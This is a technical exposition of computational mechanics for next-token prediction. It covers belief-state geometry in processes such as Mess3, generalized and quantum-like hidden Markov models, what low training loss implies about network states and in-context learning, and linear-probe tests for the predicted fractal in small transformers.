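$$T^{(a)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.42 & 0.03 & 0.03 \\ 0.09 & 0.14 & 0.03 \\ 0.09 & 0.03 & 0.14 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
T^{(b)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.14 & 0.09 & 0.03 \\ 0.03 & 0.42 & 0.03 \\ 0.03 & 0.09 & 0.14 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
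T^{(c)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.14 & 0.03 & 0.09 \\ 0.03 & 0.14 & 0.09 \\ 0.03 & 0.03 & 0.42 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For example, the 0.42 in the first matrix is the probability of staying in state 1 and then emitting a, $0.7 \times 0.6$.

The three states are equally common, so the initial belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Multiplying it by $T^{(a)}$ gives (0.2, 0.067, 0.067), whose entries sum to 1/3, the probability of a. Dividing by that sum gives the updated belief, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

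Each later update has two steps. First, the observer accounts for a possible change of state, which multiplies each entry's distance from 1/3 by 0.55, so (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) becomes (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). This factor is $1 - 3x$, an eigenvalue of the summed matrix $T$. Then the observer multiplies each entry by the probability of the new token in that state. If the token is another a, the result is (0.288, 0.052, 0.052), which normalises to (0.735, 0.133, 0.133). If it is b, the result is (0.096, 0.156, 0.052), which normalises to (0.316, 0.513, 0.171).

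| Context | Belief in states 1, 2, 3 | Probability that a, b, c comes next |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| a | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.392, 0.304, 0.304 |
| aa | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.422, 0.289, 0.289 |
| ab | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0.329, 0.373, 0.298 |
| ba | 0.513, 0.316, 0.171 | 0.373, 0.329, 0.298 |

The order of the tokens matters because the state may have changed since the earlier token. For the same reason, the observer never becomes certain of the state. A long run of a's raises the probability of state 1 towards 9/11 (about 0.818), but no higher.

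The probability that the next token is a equals $0.26 + 0.22\,\eta_1$, where $\eta_1$ is the probability of state 1, and the same formula holds for b and c with their corresponding states. Different beliefs therefore give different forecasts, so each recurrent belief is a separate causal state. There are uncountably many of them, and the statistical complexity is infinite.

Tracking all this structure lowers the loss very little. On Mess3, a predictor with no context averages 1.585 bits per token. One token of context lowers that to 1.574, and two lower it to 1.572. Even an observer who could see the hidden state would average 1.519. Although an exact predictor needs uncountably many states, one that remembers only two tokens is close to optimal.

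### How the updates produce a fractal

A belief over three states is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, the centre stands for equal probability for all three, and the distance from each side is proportional to the probability of the state at the opposite corner.

The update for a moves every point of the triangle into a smaller triangle with corners at (0.875, 0.063, 0.063), (0.346, 0.538, 0.115) and (0.346, 0.115, 0.538), which covers about 22% of the original area. The updates for b and c shrink the triangle towards their own corners in the same way. After any context that ends in a, the belief lies in a's small triangle. If the context ends in ba, the belief lies in a still smaller region, which the update for a produces from b's triangle. The last two tokens place the belief in one of nine regions, and the last $n$ tokens place it in one of $3^n$,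 though the regions partly overlap. Each region contains a shrunken, slightly distorted copy of the whole set of beliefs, which makes the set a fractal.

The three small triangles together cover at most 67% of the large one. It follows from the matrices that each further token reduces the total area of the regions by at least another 11%, so the area shrinks to zero. Marzen and Crutchfield plotted 2,391,484 beliefs for these values of $\alpha$ and $x$, one for every context of up to 13 tokens, and estimated the set's box-counting dimension at about 1.8. The number of boxes of side $\varepsilon$ needed to cover the set therefore grows roughly as $(1/\varepsilon)^{1.8}$. The exponent would be 1 for a curve and 2 for a filled triangle.

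The dimension also limits how fast the number of boxes must grow as a finite approximation improves. Marzen and Crutchfield argue that if a predictor records only which box contains the belief, the information it loses about the future shrinks at least about as fast as the side of the box. For Mess3, halving the loss therefore takes at most about 3.5 times as many boxes, in the limit of small losses.

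Jurgens and Crutchfield identify this construction as an iterated function system, which repeatedly applies a map chosen at random from a fixed set and is the standard way to generate fractals. Here each token has its own map, and the current belief sets the probability of each. Because the maps bring points closer together, two observers who start with different beliefs but see the same tokens will converge on the same belief.

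The shape depends heavily on the parameters. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.6, Jurgens and Crutchfield found that the beliefs nearly fill the triangle when $x$ is small, shrink to three points at $x = 1/3$, and spread out into a fractal again at larger $x$. At $x = 1/3$, the next state is equally likely to be any of the three, whatever the current state. The three beliefs assign different probabilities to the current state but give the same forecast, so the process is equivalent to rolling a fair three-sided die and has one causal state.

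### Reducing the description to its smallest linear form

Belief states depend on the source as well as on the process, and different sources can generate the same process. In the Simple Nonunifilar Source, let $p$ be the probability of leaving A at each step and $q$ the probability of leaving B. The gap between one 0 and the next is a random wait in A plus a random wait in B. Swapping $p$ and $q$ swaps the two waits, which changes the beliefs but leaves the sum of the waits, and therefore the process, unchanged. Jurgens and Crutchfield also give a three-state source that generates the same process for suitable values of $p$ and $q$.

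| Context | Belief, $p=1/2$, $q=2/3$ | Belief, $p=2/3$, $q=1/2$ | Belief, three-state source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 01 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/3, 2/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| 011 | (3/8, 5/8) | (1/6, 5/6) | (5/12, 5/12, 1/6) |

In each column, the three points lie on a straight line, and the belief after 011 is 5/4 as far from the belief after 0 as the belief after 01 is. The linear map $(u, v) \mapsto (u - v/3,\ 4v/3)$ turns every belief in the first column into the corresponding belief in the second. The probability that the next token is 0 follows the same pattern in all three columns, with values 0, 1/3 and 5/12.

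To separate what belongs to the process from what belongs to the source, one can drop the requirement that the entries be probabilities. A generalized hidden Markov model (GHMM), as Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, define it, consists of an initial row vector $\eta_\varnothing$ and a matrix $T^{(x)}$ for each token. The entries may be negative. The sum of the matrices, $T$, must leave some column vector $\mathbf{1}$ unchanged, and $\eta_\varnothing \mathbf{1}$ must equal 1. The probability of a string $w = x_1 \cdots x_n$ is

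$$\Pr(w) = \eta_\varnothing\, T^{(x_1)} \cdots T^{(x_n)}\, \mathbf{1},$$

and this must never be negative. An ordinary hidden Markov model is the special case in which the matrices have no negative entries and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

After the context $w$, the model's state is the predictive vector

$$\eta_w = \frac{\eta_\varnothing\, T^{(w)}}{\eta_\varnothing\, T^{(w)}\, \mathbf{1}},$$

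where $T^{(w)}$ is the product of the matrices for the tokens in $w$. This is the same calculation as the belief update, but the result need not be a list of probabilities. It still fixes the probability of every future string $v$, which is $\eta_w T^{(v)} \mathbf{1}$. That expression is linear in $\eta_w$, so if one predictive vector lies halfway between two others, its forecast for every future string is the average of theirs.

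A GHMM can have more dimensions than the process needs. The beliefs may span only part of the vector space. In the three-state source from the table, the first two entries of the belief are equal after every context, so the beliefs span only two of the three dimensions. It may also have directions along which the beliefs vary without changing the probability of any future. In the source with the Cantor set of beliefs, the vectors $T^{(v)} \mathbf{1}$ are all multiples of $\mathbf{1}$, so moving along the line of beliefs changes no probability, and one dimension is enough.

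The reduction therefore first keeps only the span of the vectors that contexts produce, which Riechers and Elliott (2025) call the history space in *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models*. It then treats two vectors as the same if their difference gives zero when multiplied by $T^{(v)} \mathbf{1}$ for every string $v$. The number of dimensions left is the minimum for any GHMM of the process.

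One can also find this number without starting from a model. Make an infinite table, known as a Hankel matrix, whose rows are the possible pasts $u$, whose columns are the possible futures $v$, and whose entries are the probabilities $\Pr(uv)$. Its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is the smallest number of dimensions. For the process in the table above, the rows and columns for the empty string and for 0 are enough to show that the rank is at least two:

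$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \Pr(0) \\ \Pr(0) & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom right entry is zero because 00 never occurs. The two rows are independent, and a source with two states exists, so the rank is exactly two.

The process also determines the arrangement of the predictive vectors. Each context's complete forecast, meaning its probabilities for all future strings, is a point in a very large vector space. These points depend only on the process. In a GHMM with no redundant dimensions, the map from predictive vectors to forecasts is linear, and different vectors give different forecasts. Each such model is therefore a choice of coordinates for the same set of points. An invertible linear map relates any two models of minimal dimension, as Fanizza, Lumbreras and Winter (2022) state in *Quantum theory in finite dimension cannot explain every general process*.

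A linear map preserves dimension, straight lines and ratios of distances along a line, but it can change lengths and angles. The Mess3 beliefs lie in a plane and form a fractal of dimension 1.8, and both of these are therefore properties of the process. Drawing them in an equilateral triangle is a convention, and a stretched copy of the fractal contains the same information.

Riechers and Elliott also describe a standard choice of coordinates. Their algorithm lists just enough contexts and future strings to span the space and builds the model from the probabilities that connect them. Once the order of the tokens in the alphabet is fixed, every model of the same process has the same standard form, so comparing these forms shows whether two models are equivalent. Comparing string probabilities also works, because two linear models with at most $n$ dimensions generate the same process if they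 give the same probability to every string of length $2n-1$. For two two-state sources, these strings are three tokens long.

### Two senses of "minimal"

The causal states sort pasts into the fewest classes of any sorting that predicts as well, and the reduced GHMM uses the fewest dimensions. The number of classes can be very different from the number of dimensions. The Simple Nonunifilar Source generates a process with infinitely many causal states, all on a line in a two-dimensional space. Mess3 has uncountably many causal states in three dimensions, or in a plane without the dimension that normalisation fixes.

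Neither description is better in general. The number of causal states matters for a device that stores one of a finite number of labels, and such a device can't predict Mess3 exactly. A device that stores real numbers needs only two of them for Mess3, but it must store them to unlimited precision, and its update includes a division. The number of dimensions doesn't tell us how many vectors there are or how often they change. The Even Process and the Simple Nonunifilar Source both need two dimensions, but the Even Process has two recurrent vectors and the Simple Nonunifilar Source has an infinite sequence of them.

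Fanizza and colleagues note that simple linear algebra gives a minimal linear description, or GHMM, from the probabilities of strings, whereas no comparable method exists for the smallest classical or quantum model. However, a GHMM's matrices can have negative entries, so the probabilities it gives are not automatically non-negative. Guaranteeing non-negative probabilities requires finding a convex region of vectors that every update maps into itself and in which no token has a negative probability.

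### The Bloch Walk, a process with no finite hidden Markov model

The shape of that region separates three classes of process. An ordinary hidden Markov model with finitely many states requires a region with finitely many corners, one for each state. The triangle is such a region for Mess3. Some processes have a small GHMM for which no region with finitely many corners works.

The Bloch Walk, which Riechers, Elliott and Shai introduced, is one of these. It has four tokens, 0 to 3, and predictive vectors of the form $(1, x, z)$, where the point $(x, z)$ lies in a disc of radius 1. For the parameter values in their experiments, two of the matrices are approximately

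$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.250 & 0 & 0.069 \\ 0 & -0.240 & 0 \\ 0.069 & 0 & 0.250 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
T^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.250 & 0.069 & 0 \\ 0.069 & 0.250 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -0.240 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrices for 1 and 3 are the same as those for 0 and 2, except that 0.069 becomes $-0.069$. $\mathbf{1}$ is the column vector $(1, 0, 0)$, so the probability of each token is the first entry of the product.

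The walk starts at the centre of the disc, where all four tokens have probability 1/4. A 0 moves the point to $z = 0.275$, which makes another 0 slightly more likely (0.269) and a 1 slightly less likely (0.231). A second 0 moves it to $z = 0.511$. If a 2 follows the first 0 instead, the point moves to $x = 0.275$ and $z = -0.264$. The 2 has reversed the effect of the 0, so a 1 is now more likely than a 0.

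The disc comes from quantum theory. Physicists represent the state of a qubit, the smallest quantum memory, as a point in a ball called the Bloch ball. Points on the surface are states of certainty, of which a classical bit has only two, and points inside represent uncertainty. Each token of the Bloch Walk corresponds to one outcome of a measurement on the qubit. Describing a qubit's state takes four real numbers: three coordinates in the ball and one that fixes normalisation. In this process one coordinate is always zero, so the states lie in a flat disc and three numbers are enough to describe them.

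The edge of the disc is a continuous curve of such states, so no finite set of hidden states can replace it. Riechers, Elliott and Shai report that any classical hidden Markov model of this process would need infinitely many states.

"Quantum" here refers to a type of mathematical description. The tokens are ordinary symbols, and the one-qubit model needs only the three-by-three matrices above, so neither generating nor predicting the process requires a quantum device. Quantum computers are useful because their state spaces grow quickly with the number of qubits. A model with $N$ qubits can require up to $4^N$ real dimensions, which soon exceeds what any ordinary computer can store.

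The quantum literature also counts dimensions differently. Physicists say a qubit has dimension two, although a linear model of it can need four real dimensions. Riechers and Elliott prove that a process whose smallest GHMM has $\ell$ dimensions needs a quantum memory of dimension at least $\sqrt{\ell}$. They give one example in which a qubit generates a process whose smallest GHMM has four dimensions, and another in which the quantum model is no smaller than the GHMM.

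### The Moon process, with no finite quantum model either

Fanizza and colleagues constructed processes that have a small GHMM but that no finite quantum memory can generate. Riechers, Elliott and Shai call one of these the Moon process. It has three tokens, a, b and c, and, with the parameter values they use,

$$T^{(a)} = \nu \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
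T^{(b)} = \nu \begin{pmatrix} e & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
T^{(c)} = \nu \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -\ln 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The constant $\nu$, about 0.261, gives the summed matrix a largest eigenvalue of 1.

The token a is a reset. Whatever came before, the vector afterwards is a multiple of $(1, -1, -1)$. If $m$ b's and $n$ c's follow in any order, the vector is proportional to

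$$(e^{s},\ -1-s,\ -1), \qquad s = m - n \ln 2.$$

After a reset, the observer needs to remember only the number $s$. For example, the contexts abc and acb give exactly the same forecast. The probability that the next symbol is a is zero right after a reset, 5.7% after ab, and 9.0% after ac. Because $\ln 2$ is irrational, no two combinations of $m$ and $n$ give the same $s$, so there are infinitely many causal states, and they lie along a curve.

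The exponential in that curve rules out every finite quantum memory. The region of possible states of any such memory can be described by finitely many polynomial inequalities. Fanizza and colleagues chose the matrices so that only one closed convex region is compatible with the process, and its boundary is the graph of an exponential function, which no finite set of polynomial inequalities can describe. Researchers call the process "post-quantum" because it falls under a class of theories more general than quantum mechanics. As with the Bloch Walk, computing its probabilities takes only small matrices of real numbers.

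| Process | Causal states | Linear dimensions | Finite hidden Markov model | Finite quantum model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 2 | 2 | yes | yes |
| Simple Nonunifilar Source | infinite | 2 | yes | yes |
| Mess3 ($\alpha = 0.6$, $x = 0.15$) | infinite | 3 | yes | yes |
| Bloch Walk | infinite | 3 | no | yes |
| Moon | infinite | 3 | no | no |

The entries in the last two columns refer to exact reproduction. Fanizza and colleagues discuss an older family of processes that depends on an angle. If the angle is a fraction $s/t$ of $\pi$ in lowest terms, the smallest hidden Markov model has $t$ states, and if it is an irrational multiple of $\pi$, no finite one exists. A tiny change in the angle can therefore turn a process with a finite model into one without, and nobody could tell from a finite sample which kind produced it. The number of linear dimensions, by contrast, is four for typical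 angles of either kind. Fanizza and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how small a classical model can be if one accepts a given error.

*What Arranges Features in Activation Space?* draws a related distinction between the features a predictor needs, which the data determine, and the geometry of the predictor's beliefs, which the class of the generator determines. That geometry is a simplex (a triangle generalised to any number of states) for a classical source, a set of Bloch vectors for a quantum source, and a more general set of vectors otherwise. This is compatible with the claim that the geometry depends only on the process, because the process determines the smallest class of generator that can produce it.

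### Independent routes to the same object

Researchers in other fields arrived at the same linear description with different aims. Herbert Jaeger proposed observable operator models in 1997, with one linear operator per observed symbol, as in a GHMM. In 2001 Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed predictive state representations for agents that act on their surroundings. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) explains that both models replace hidden states with predictions of the outcomes of possible tests.

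In Mess3, the probability of each state is $(\Pr(\text{next token}) - 0.26)/0.22$, where $\Pr(\text{next token})$ is the probability that the next token is the one matching that state. An observer can therefore replace the belief (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) with the forecast (0.392, 0.304, 0.304) without losing information. The forecasts form the same fractal as the beliefs at 0.22 times the size, and they refer only to what can be observed. For other processes, next-token probabilities are not enough, and the forecast must include probabilities of longer strings.

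*Predictive State Representations* gives two practical reasons for building models entirely from observable quantities. Such models should be easier to learn from data than models with hidden states, where learning algorithms tend to get stuck in poor solutions. They also avoid the severe limits of models that use only a fixed window of recent tokens.

Computer scientists call the same structure a weighted or multiplicity automaton. *Planning in POMDPs Using Multiplicity Automata* (2012) applies it to partially observable Markov decision processes, which are hidden Markov models whose transitions also depend on an agent's actions. The paper proves that the size of the smallest automaton equals the rank of the Hankel matrix and never exceeds the number of hidden states.

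## Working out what the theory requires of a network

The training loss depends only on the probabilities a network outputs, so any claim about its internal states has to be derived from that loss. The derivation is a proof for recurrent networks, but it is incomplete for transformers, and Shai and colleagues supply the missing step as a hypothesis.

### From low loss to distinct states

Let $c(\ell)$ be a network's average loss on the token that follows a context of $\ell$ tokens. The expected loss on a training sequence of $L$ tokens is the sum of these terms. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, compare each term with $h(\ell)$, the average entropy of the same token under the true probabilities:

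$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} c(\ell), \qquad c(\ell) \ge h(\ell).$$

The two are equal only if the network gives the true next-token probabilities after every context of that length that can occur. A good prediction in one context can't make up for a bad one in another, because the loss in each context has its own minimum. Contexts that never occur add nothing to the loss, so the network's predictions after them can be anything.

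A recurrent network's predictions depend on the past only through its state. Suppose it reaches the same state after two pasts, $u$ and $v$, that give different probabilities for some future string $w$. As the network reads $w$, its states and predictions are the same after $u$ as after $v$. But the true probability of $w$ is a product of next-token probabilities, so at least one of these must differ between the two pasts. At the first token whose probability differs, the network mispredicts after $u$, after $v$ or after both.

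The error can come later than the merge that causes it. Shai and colleagues use a source called Zero-One-Random, which repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Suppose an observer doesn't know where in this cycle the sequence began. After either 01 or 10, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case (010) and 1 in the second (100). A recurrent network that merged 01 and 10 could still predict the third token as well as possible. When the third token is 0, however, its loss on the fourth would average at least 1 bit, whereas a network that kept the two histories separate could predict that token with certainty.

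In the Even Process, merging states A and B immediately raises a network's loss from 0.667 to 0.918 bits per token, so it predicts no better than a network that ignores the past. In general, the immediate increase in loss from a merge is the entropy of the pooled forecast minus the average entropy of the separate forecasts. This difference is zero for 01 and 10 in the Zero-One-Random process, where merging them raises the loss only on later tokens.

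### Why the argument is weaker for transformers

In a transformer, attention at a later position can read the keys and values of every earlier token, so the vector at the current position doesn't have to carry all the information needed for later predictions. If two different pasts produce identical vectors at position 50, the network can still distinguish them at position 51 by attending to earlier positions. In the Even Process, it could recompute the parity at each position instead of storing it.

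The argument therefore applies only to the stored activations as a whole. If two pasts have different futures, their activations must differ in at least one position and layer. This requirement is very weak because the stored activations normally include a vector for each token of the text, so a transformer can meet it before it has computed anything.

Shai and colleagues accept that the theorem's implication for transformers is "much less obvious" than for recurrent networks. They hypothesize something stronger, that to predict the next token as well as possible, a transformer needs all the information about the entire future somewhere in the layers of the residual stream at each position. Training might favour this solution because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a later position has only a few steps in which to redo earlier work and can save some of them by reading a result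 that an earlier position has already computed. But this doesn't show that low loss requires such a solution.

Low loss does constrain the final-layer vector at each position, because the next-token probabilities are computed directly from it. In Mess3, those probabilities determine the belief state, so a transformer that predicts Mess3 perfectly must have the full belief state in its final vector. In the Zero-One-Random process, the sequences 01 and 10 give the same next-token probabilities, so the final vector can be the same for both. Later positions could not use a distinction in that vector anyway, because no attention layer follows it.

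### What low loss leaves open

Even for a recurrent network, the proof shows only that pasts with different futures lead to different states, not that a linear probe can recover the beliefs from those states. A network can scramble its state in any reversible way, as long as its later computations undo the scrambling. With Mess3, for example, this could happen in a transformer's final layer. The log-probabilities are a linear function of the final vector (after a normalisation step), but the belief is a linear function of the probabilities. The final vector therefore determines the belief, but the relation between them is nonlinear.

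A network can predict perfectly without representing the belief geometry linearly. Shai and colleagues report an example, a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand at a hackathon in June 2024. It perfectly solves the prediction task for the Random-Random-XOR process (RRXOR), which repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or (1 if the bits differ, 0 if they match).

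With the exclusive-or, for example, a network could store the last two bits and the position in the cycle, which together determine every future probability. A linear probe for the belief state would still fail, because the belief state has separate entries for "the next bit is certainly 0" and "the next bit is certainly 1", and no weighted sum of the two stored bits indicates whether they match.

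Shai and colleagues respond that the linear representations in their trained transformers are therefore a non-trivial empirical finding about what gradient descent produces. In the AXRP episode *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Filan asked whether there was a good explanation for the linearity. Shai had none, and said that the theory implies the mixed-state presentation should be in the network but "doesn't say how or where". Riechers had expected the geometry to be at least stretched. A linear-probe experiment therefore tests both the theorem and the assumption that training produces a linear representation. If the probe fails, that assumption may be wrong rather than the theorem.

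In a recurrent network with several layers, each layer carries its own state forward, and the proof also allows the distinctions to be spread over all of them.

Networks can also store more than they need. Shalizi and Crutchfield's minimality theorem compares predictors by how much they remember, but the training loss doesn't penalize memory. On the Even Process, a recurrent network that kept the exact number of 1s since the last 0 would have the same loss as one that kept only the parity. Causal states are the minimum a network must distinguish to predict optimally, and finding them with a probe doesn't rule out further distinctions.

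Low loss also does not require a network to calculate with Bayes' rule. In a recurrent network that predicts perfectly, each state belongs to one class of pasts with the same distribution over futures, and each new token must move the network to a state in the correct next class. These updates must agree with Bayesian updating, but the network can compute them by any method that gives the same results, including a lookup table. A transformer may not update a state from token to token, because it can recompute each prediction from the tokens. Shai and colleagues said in their first account of the work that they had tested whether the beliefs were present, but not how the network updates them.

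### Networks that predict imperfectly

Real networks don't reach the minimum loss. For a recurrent network, one can turn the proof into a limit on how much its state may have lost. Suppose its loss averages $\delta$ bits above the optimum at every position. Starting from its current state $R$, it predicts the next $L$ tokens one at a time, at a total cost of $L\delta$ bits above the optimum. Nobody who knows only $R$ can have less uncertainty about those tokens than $H[X^L \mid R]$, so this cost limits how far $R$ can fall short of the causal state $S$:

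$$H[X^L \mid R] - H[X^L \mid S] \le L\delta.$$

If a network's loss is 0.001 bits per token above the optimum, its state lacks at most 0.01 bits of the available information about the next ten tokens. For the next thousand tokens, the limit is one bit, enough to hold the answer to a yes-or-no question. Low loss is therefore much stronger evidence that the state keeps distinctions that matter soon than that it keeps those that matter only in the long run.

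A network can have near-optimal loss without tracking a distinction that reduces loss only slightly. When state A of the Even Process emits a 0 only once in a hundred times, forgetting the parity raises the loss by only about 0.005 bits per token. We therefore can't tell from a loss 0.005 bits above the optimum whether a network tracks the parity.

Limited space is another reason a language model might drop distinctions. Shai and colleagues point out that the belief states for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a transformer could represent them only in compressed form. It is an open question which distinctions it would keep. Shai and Riechers gave a partial answer for small sources in the interview with Filan. They said that nearby belief states give similar forecasts for the whole future, so a network that represents its position in the belief geometry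 only roughly loses little accuracy. On this view, the fractal of an imperfect predictor should look like a blurred copy of the ideal one.

What a network must remember also depends on the length of its training sequences. Causal states are the minimal solution for predicting futures of all lengths, which Shalizi and Crutchfield call "the hardest job". A network trained on windows of fixed length has an easier task. After $\ell$ tokens of an $N$-token window, only differences in the distribution of the remaining $N-\ell$ tokens can affect the loss. In the Zero-One-Random process, merging 01 and 10 doesn't raise the loss with three-token windows, but with four-token windows it raises the loss by a full bit in the cases described above. Near the end of any training window, remembering more than the next-token probabilities no longer lowers the loss.

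### A prediction for every architecture

One prediction avoids all these difficulties because it concerns only the network's outputs. For a stationary process, $h(\ell)$ never rises as the context gets longer, since a predictor could always ignore the extra token, and $h(\ell)$ converges to the entropy rate. A network with close to the lowest possible loss must have $c(\ell)$ close to $h(\ell)$ at every position, so its average loss must closely follow the same curve, whether it is a transformer, a recurrent network or a state-space model.

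The curve contains more information than its end point. The Golden Mean Process, the Even Process and RRXOR all have an entropy rate of two thirds of a bit, but the best possible loss approaches it differently:

| Process | No context | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | Limit | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Mean | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.252 |
| Even | 0.918 | 0.874 | 0.792 | 0.770 | 0.667 | 0.918 |
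| RRXOR | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.918 | 0.907 | 0.667 | 2.000 |

The last column gives the excess entropy, which is the loss above the limit, summed over all context lengths. In the Golden Mean Process, one token reveals the state, so the loss reaches its limit after one token. In RRXOR, any two neighbouring bits are independent, so the first token doesn't help predict the second, and the observer needs many tokens to work out where the groups of three begin. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* fits exponential curves to the excess loss, which falls by about 19% per token for RRXOR and about 29% for the Even Process.

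Riechers and colleagues calculated such curves from the mixed-state presentations of several small sources and trained two-layer transformers on the sequences. During training, the loss at each position converged to the predicted curve. The curve is flat for a biased coin, and it levels off after five tokens for a process whose next token depends on the previous five. The loss also converged to the predicted curve for the Simple Nonunifilar Source, which has infinitely many causal states.

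### In-context learning as a consequence

In-context learning is a language model's ability to get better at a task from the examples or instructions in its prompt, while its weights stay fixed. Riechers and colleagues argue that, at least for the kinds of text a model trained on, this is a necessary result of predicting the next token well. The key property of the data is that it is non-ergodic, meaning that each document comes from one of many sources and no single document shows what the others are like. As Simplex wrote in a July 2025 progress report, the network has to infer both which source is active and what state that source is in. Examples in a prompt help the network infer both.

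The simplest demonstration uses two sources. Both produce filler words and occasionally "Mr." followed by a name, which is always "Dursley" in one source and always "Wonka" in the other. A predictor can only give the two names equal probability until the first one appears, after which every later name is certain. In a transformer, an induction head can predict these later names by copying the name from its earlier occurrence.

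Riechers and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer and a two-layer GRU on these sequences. The source determined the loss curve in both cases, so the networks ended with very similar losses at each position. Both also had an abrupt drop in loss during training, which earlier research had linked to the formation of induction heads. A GRU has no attention and cannot form induction heads, so it must predict the same source by some other mechanism, which they leave to later work.

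A bag of coins gives a more quantitative test. For each sequence, the source picks one of $N$ coins, whose probabilities of heads are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and tosses it repeatedly. With very many coins, the best forecast after $k$ heads in $\ell$ tosses is that heads comes next with probability $(k+1)/(\ell+2)$. Averaged over all the coins, the loss above its limit is then approximately

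$$\frac{1}{2\ell} \text{ nats}, \quad \text{or about } \frac{0.72}{\ell} \text{ bits}.$$

Doubling the context therefore halves the remaining excess. This is a power law, which falls much more slowly than the exponential curves above. The trained transformers came close to this power law as the number of coins grew.

The loss only has to fall on average over the training mixture, and on a single task it can rise at first. Suppose the network trained on very many coins now sees tosses of a fair one. Before any toss, its loss is 1 bit, the lowest possible. After one head, it gives another head a probability of 2/3, and its average loss rises to 1.085 bits. After two tosses the average loss is 1.104 bits, and then it starts to fall. A network trained only on the fair coin would stay at 1 bit. Performance on a task in context therefore depends on the other tasks in the training data, and one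 can calculate the size of this effect without choosing an architecture.

The architecture still affected whether a network reached the curve. In the coin experiments, two-layer and five-layer transformers failed to match the curve at the first few positions unless every sequence began with a special start token. Riechers and colleagues suggest that the start token gives attention heads something to attend to when there is little context.

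The explanation is also hard to test on large language models. Their loss falls roughly as a power law with context length, as the theory predicts for non-ergodic data. But Riechers and colleagues note that nested grammatical structure can produce a power law even with a single source. Natural language is non-ergodic and has nested structure, so we can't separate the two causes by the shape of the curve.

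Many researchers are most interested in in-context learning on tasks unlike anything in the training data, and training loss doesn't measure performance on those. Suppose networks trained on the names Dursley and Wonka are given a prompt containing "Mr. Smith". An induction head would probably predict Smith after the next "Mr.", but the GRU's unknown mechanism might not. Both networks could still have the lowest possible training loss, because the name Smith never occurred in training. Simplex expects the training data to determine most of a network's behaviour on familiar input, and the architecture to matter more on unfamiliar input.

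## Testing a trained network for the predicted geometry

Low loss doesn't guarantee that a linear map can recover the beliefs from a network's activations, so researchers test this on small sources for which they can calculate the beliefs exactly.

### The procedure

The experimenter first chooses a source and computes its belief state, or predictive vector, after every possible context. The experimenter then trains a network to predict the next token in sequences from the source, without giving it the hidden states or the matrices. Shai and colleagues used sequences of ten tokens. With an alphabet of three tokens, there are 88,572 contexts of one to ten tokens, few enough to run them all through the trained network and record the activations at the last position.

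Each context $w$ now has an activation vector $a_w$ and a known belief $\eta_w$. The probe is the affine map (a matrix $W$ plus a constant vector $c$) that minimises

$$\sum_w p_w\,\lVert \eta_w - (W a_w + c)\rVert^2,$$

where $p_w$ is the probability of the context. Researchers keep the map this simple because a more flexible probe could compute the beliefs itself from a record of the tokens.

The weights $p_w$ matter because some contexts are far more common than others. In the version of Mess3 that Shai and colleagues used, ten a's in a row have a probability of about 2.6%, roughly 1,500 times the average for a ten-token context. Errors in rare contexts barely affect the training loss, so a fair test shouldn't give them much weight. Riechers and colleagues weighted contexts this way in the study that introduced the Bloch Walk, but Shai and colleagues counted all contexts equally in their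 2024 fit.

The activations can come from one layer or from all layers joined into one long vector. The final layer may lack distinctions that matter only for later tokens. Joining the layers captures these distinctions, but the probe then has 256 inputs instead of 64 in a four-layer network with 64 activations per layer.

Regularisation limits the size of the probe's weights. Without it, the fit can put very large weights on directions in activation space that hardly vary between contexts, just to reduce the error slightly. Riechers and colleagues discard directions whose variation falls below a cut-off. They choose the cut-off by ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the probe to nine tenths of the contexts and measures its error on the rest. The final fit uses all contexts, so the errors they report are not held-out errors. Shai and colleagues use ordinary regression without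 regularisation.

The usual measure of error is the mean squared distance between predicted and true beliefs, or its square root (RMSE), and interpreting it requires a baseline. For this version of Mess3, guessing (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) every time gives an RMSE of about 0.7, and the best guess from the last token alone gives about 0.3.

### The fractal in a transformer trained on Mess3

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3, the three-state source with a fractal set of beliefs, with $\alpha = 0.85$ and $x = 0.05$. The transformer had four layers, one attention head per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream, and they trained it for a million updates on batches of 64 sequences. They then fitted the probe to the final layer. The three probabilities in a belief sum to one, so the probe's outputs lie in a plane. Projected onto that plane, the activations closely resembled the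 predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

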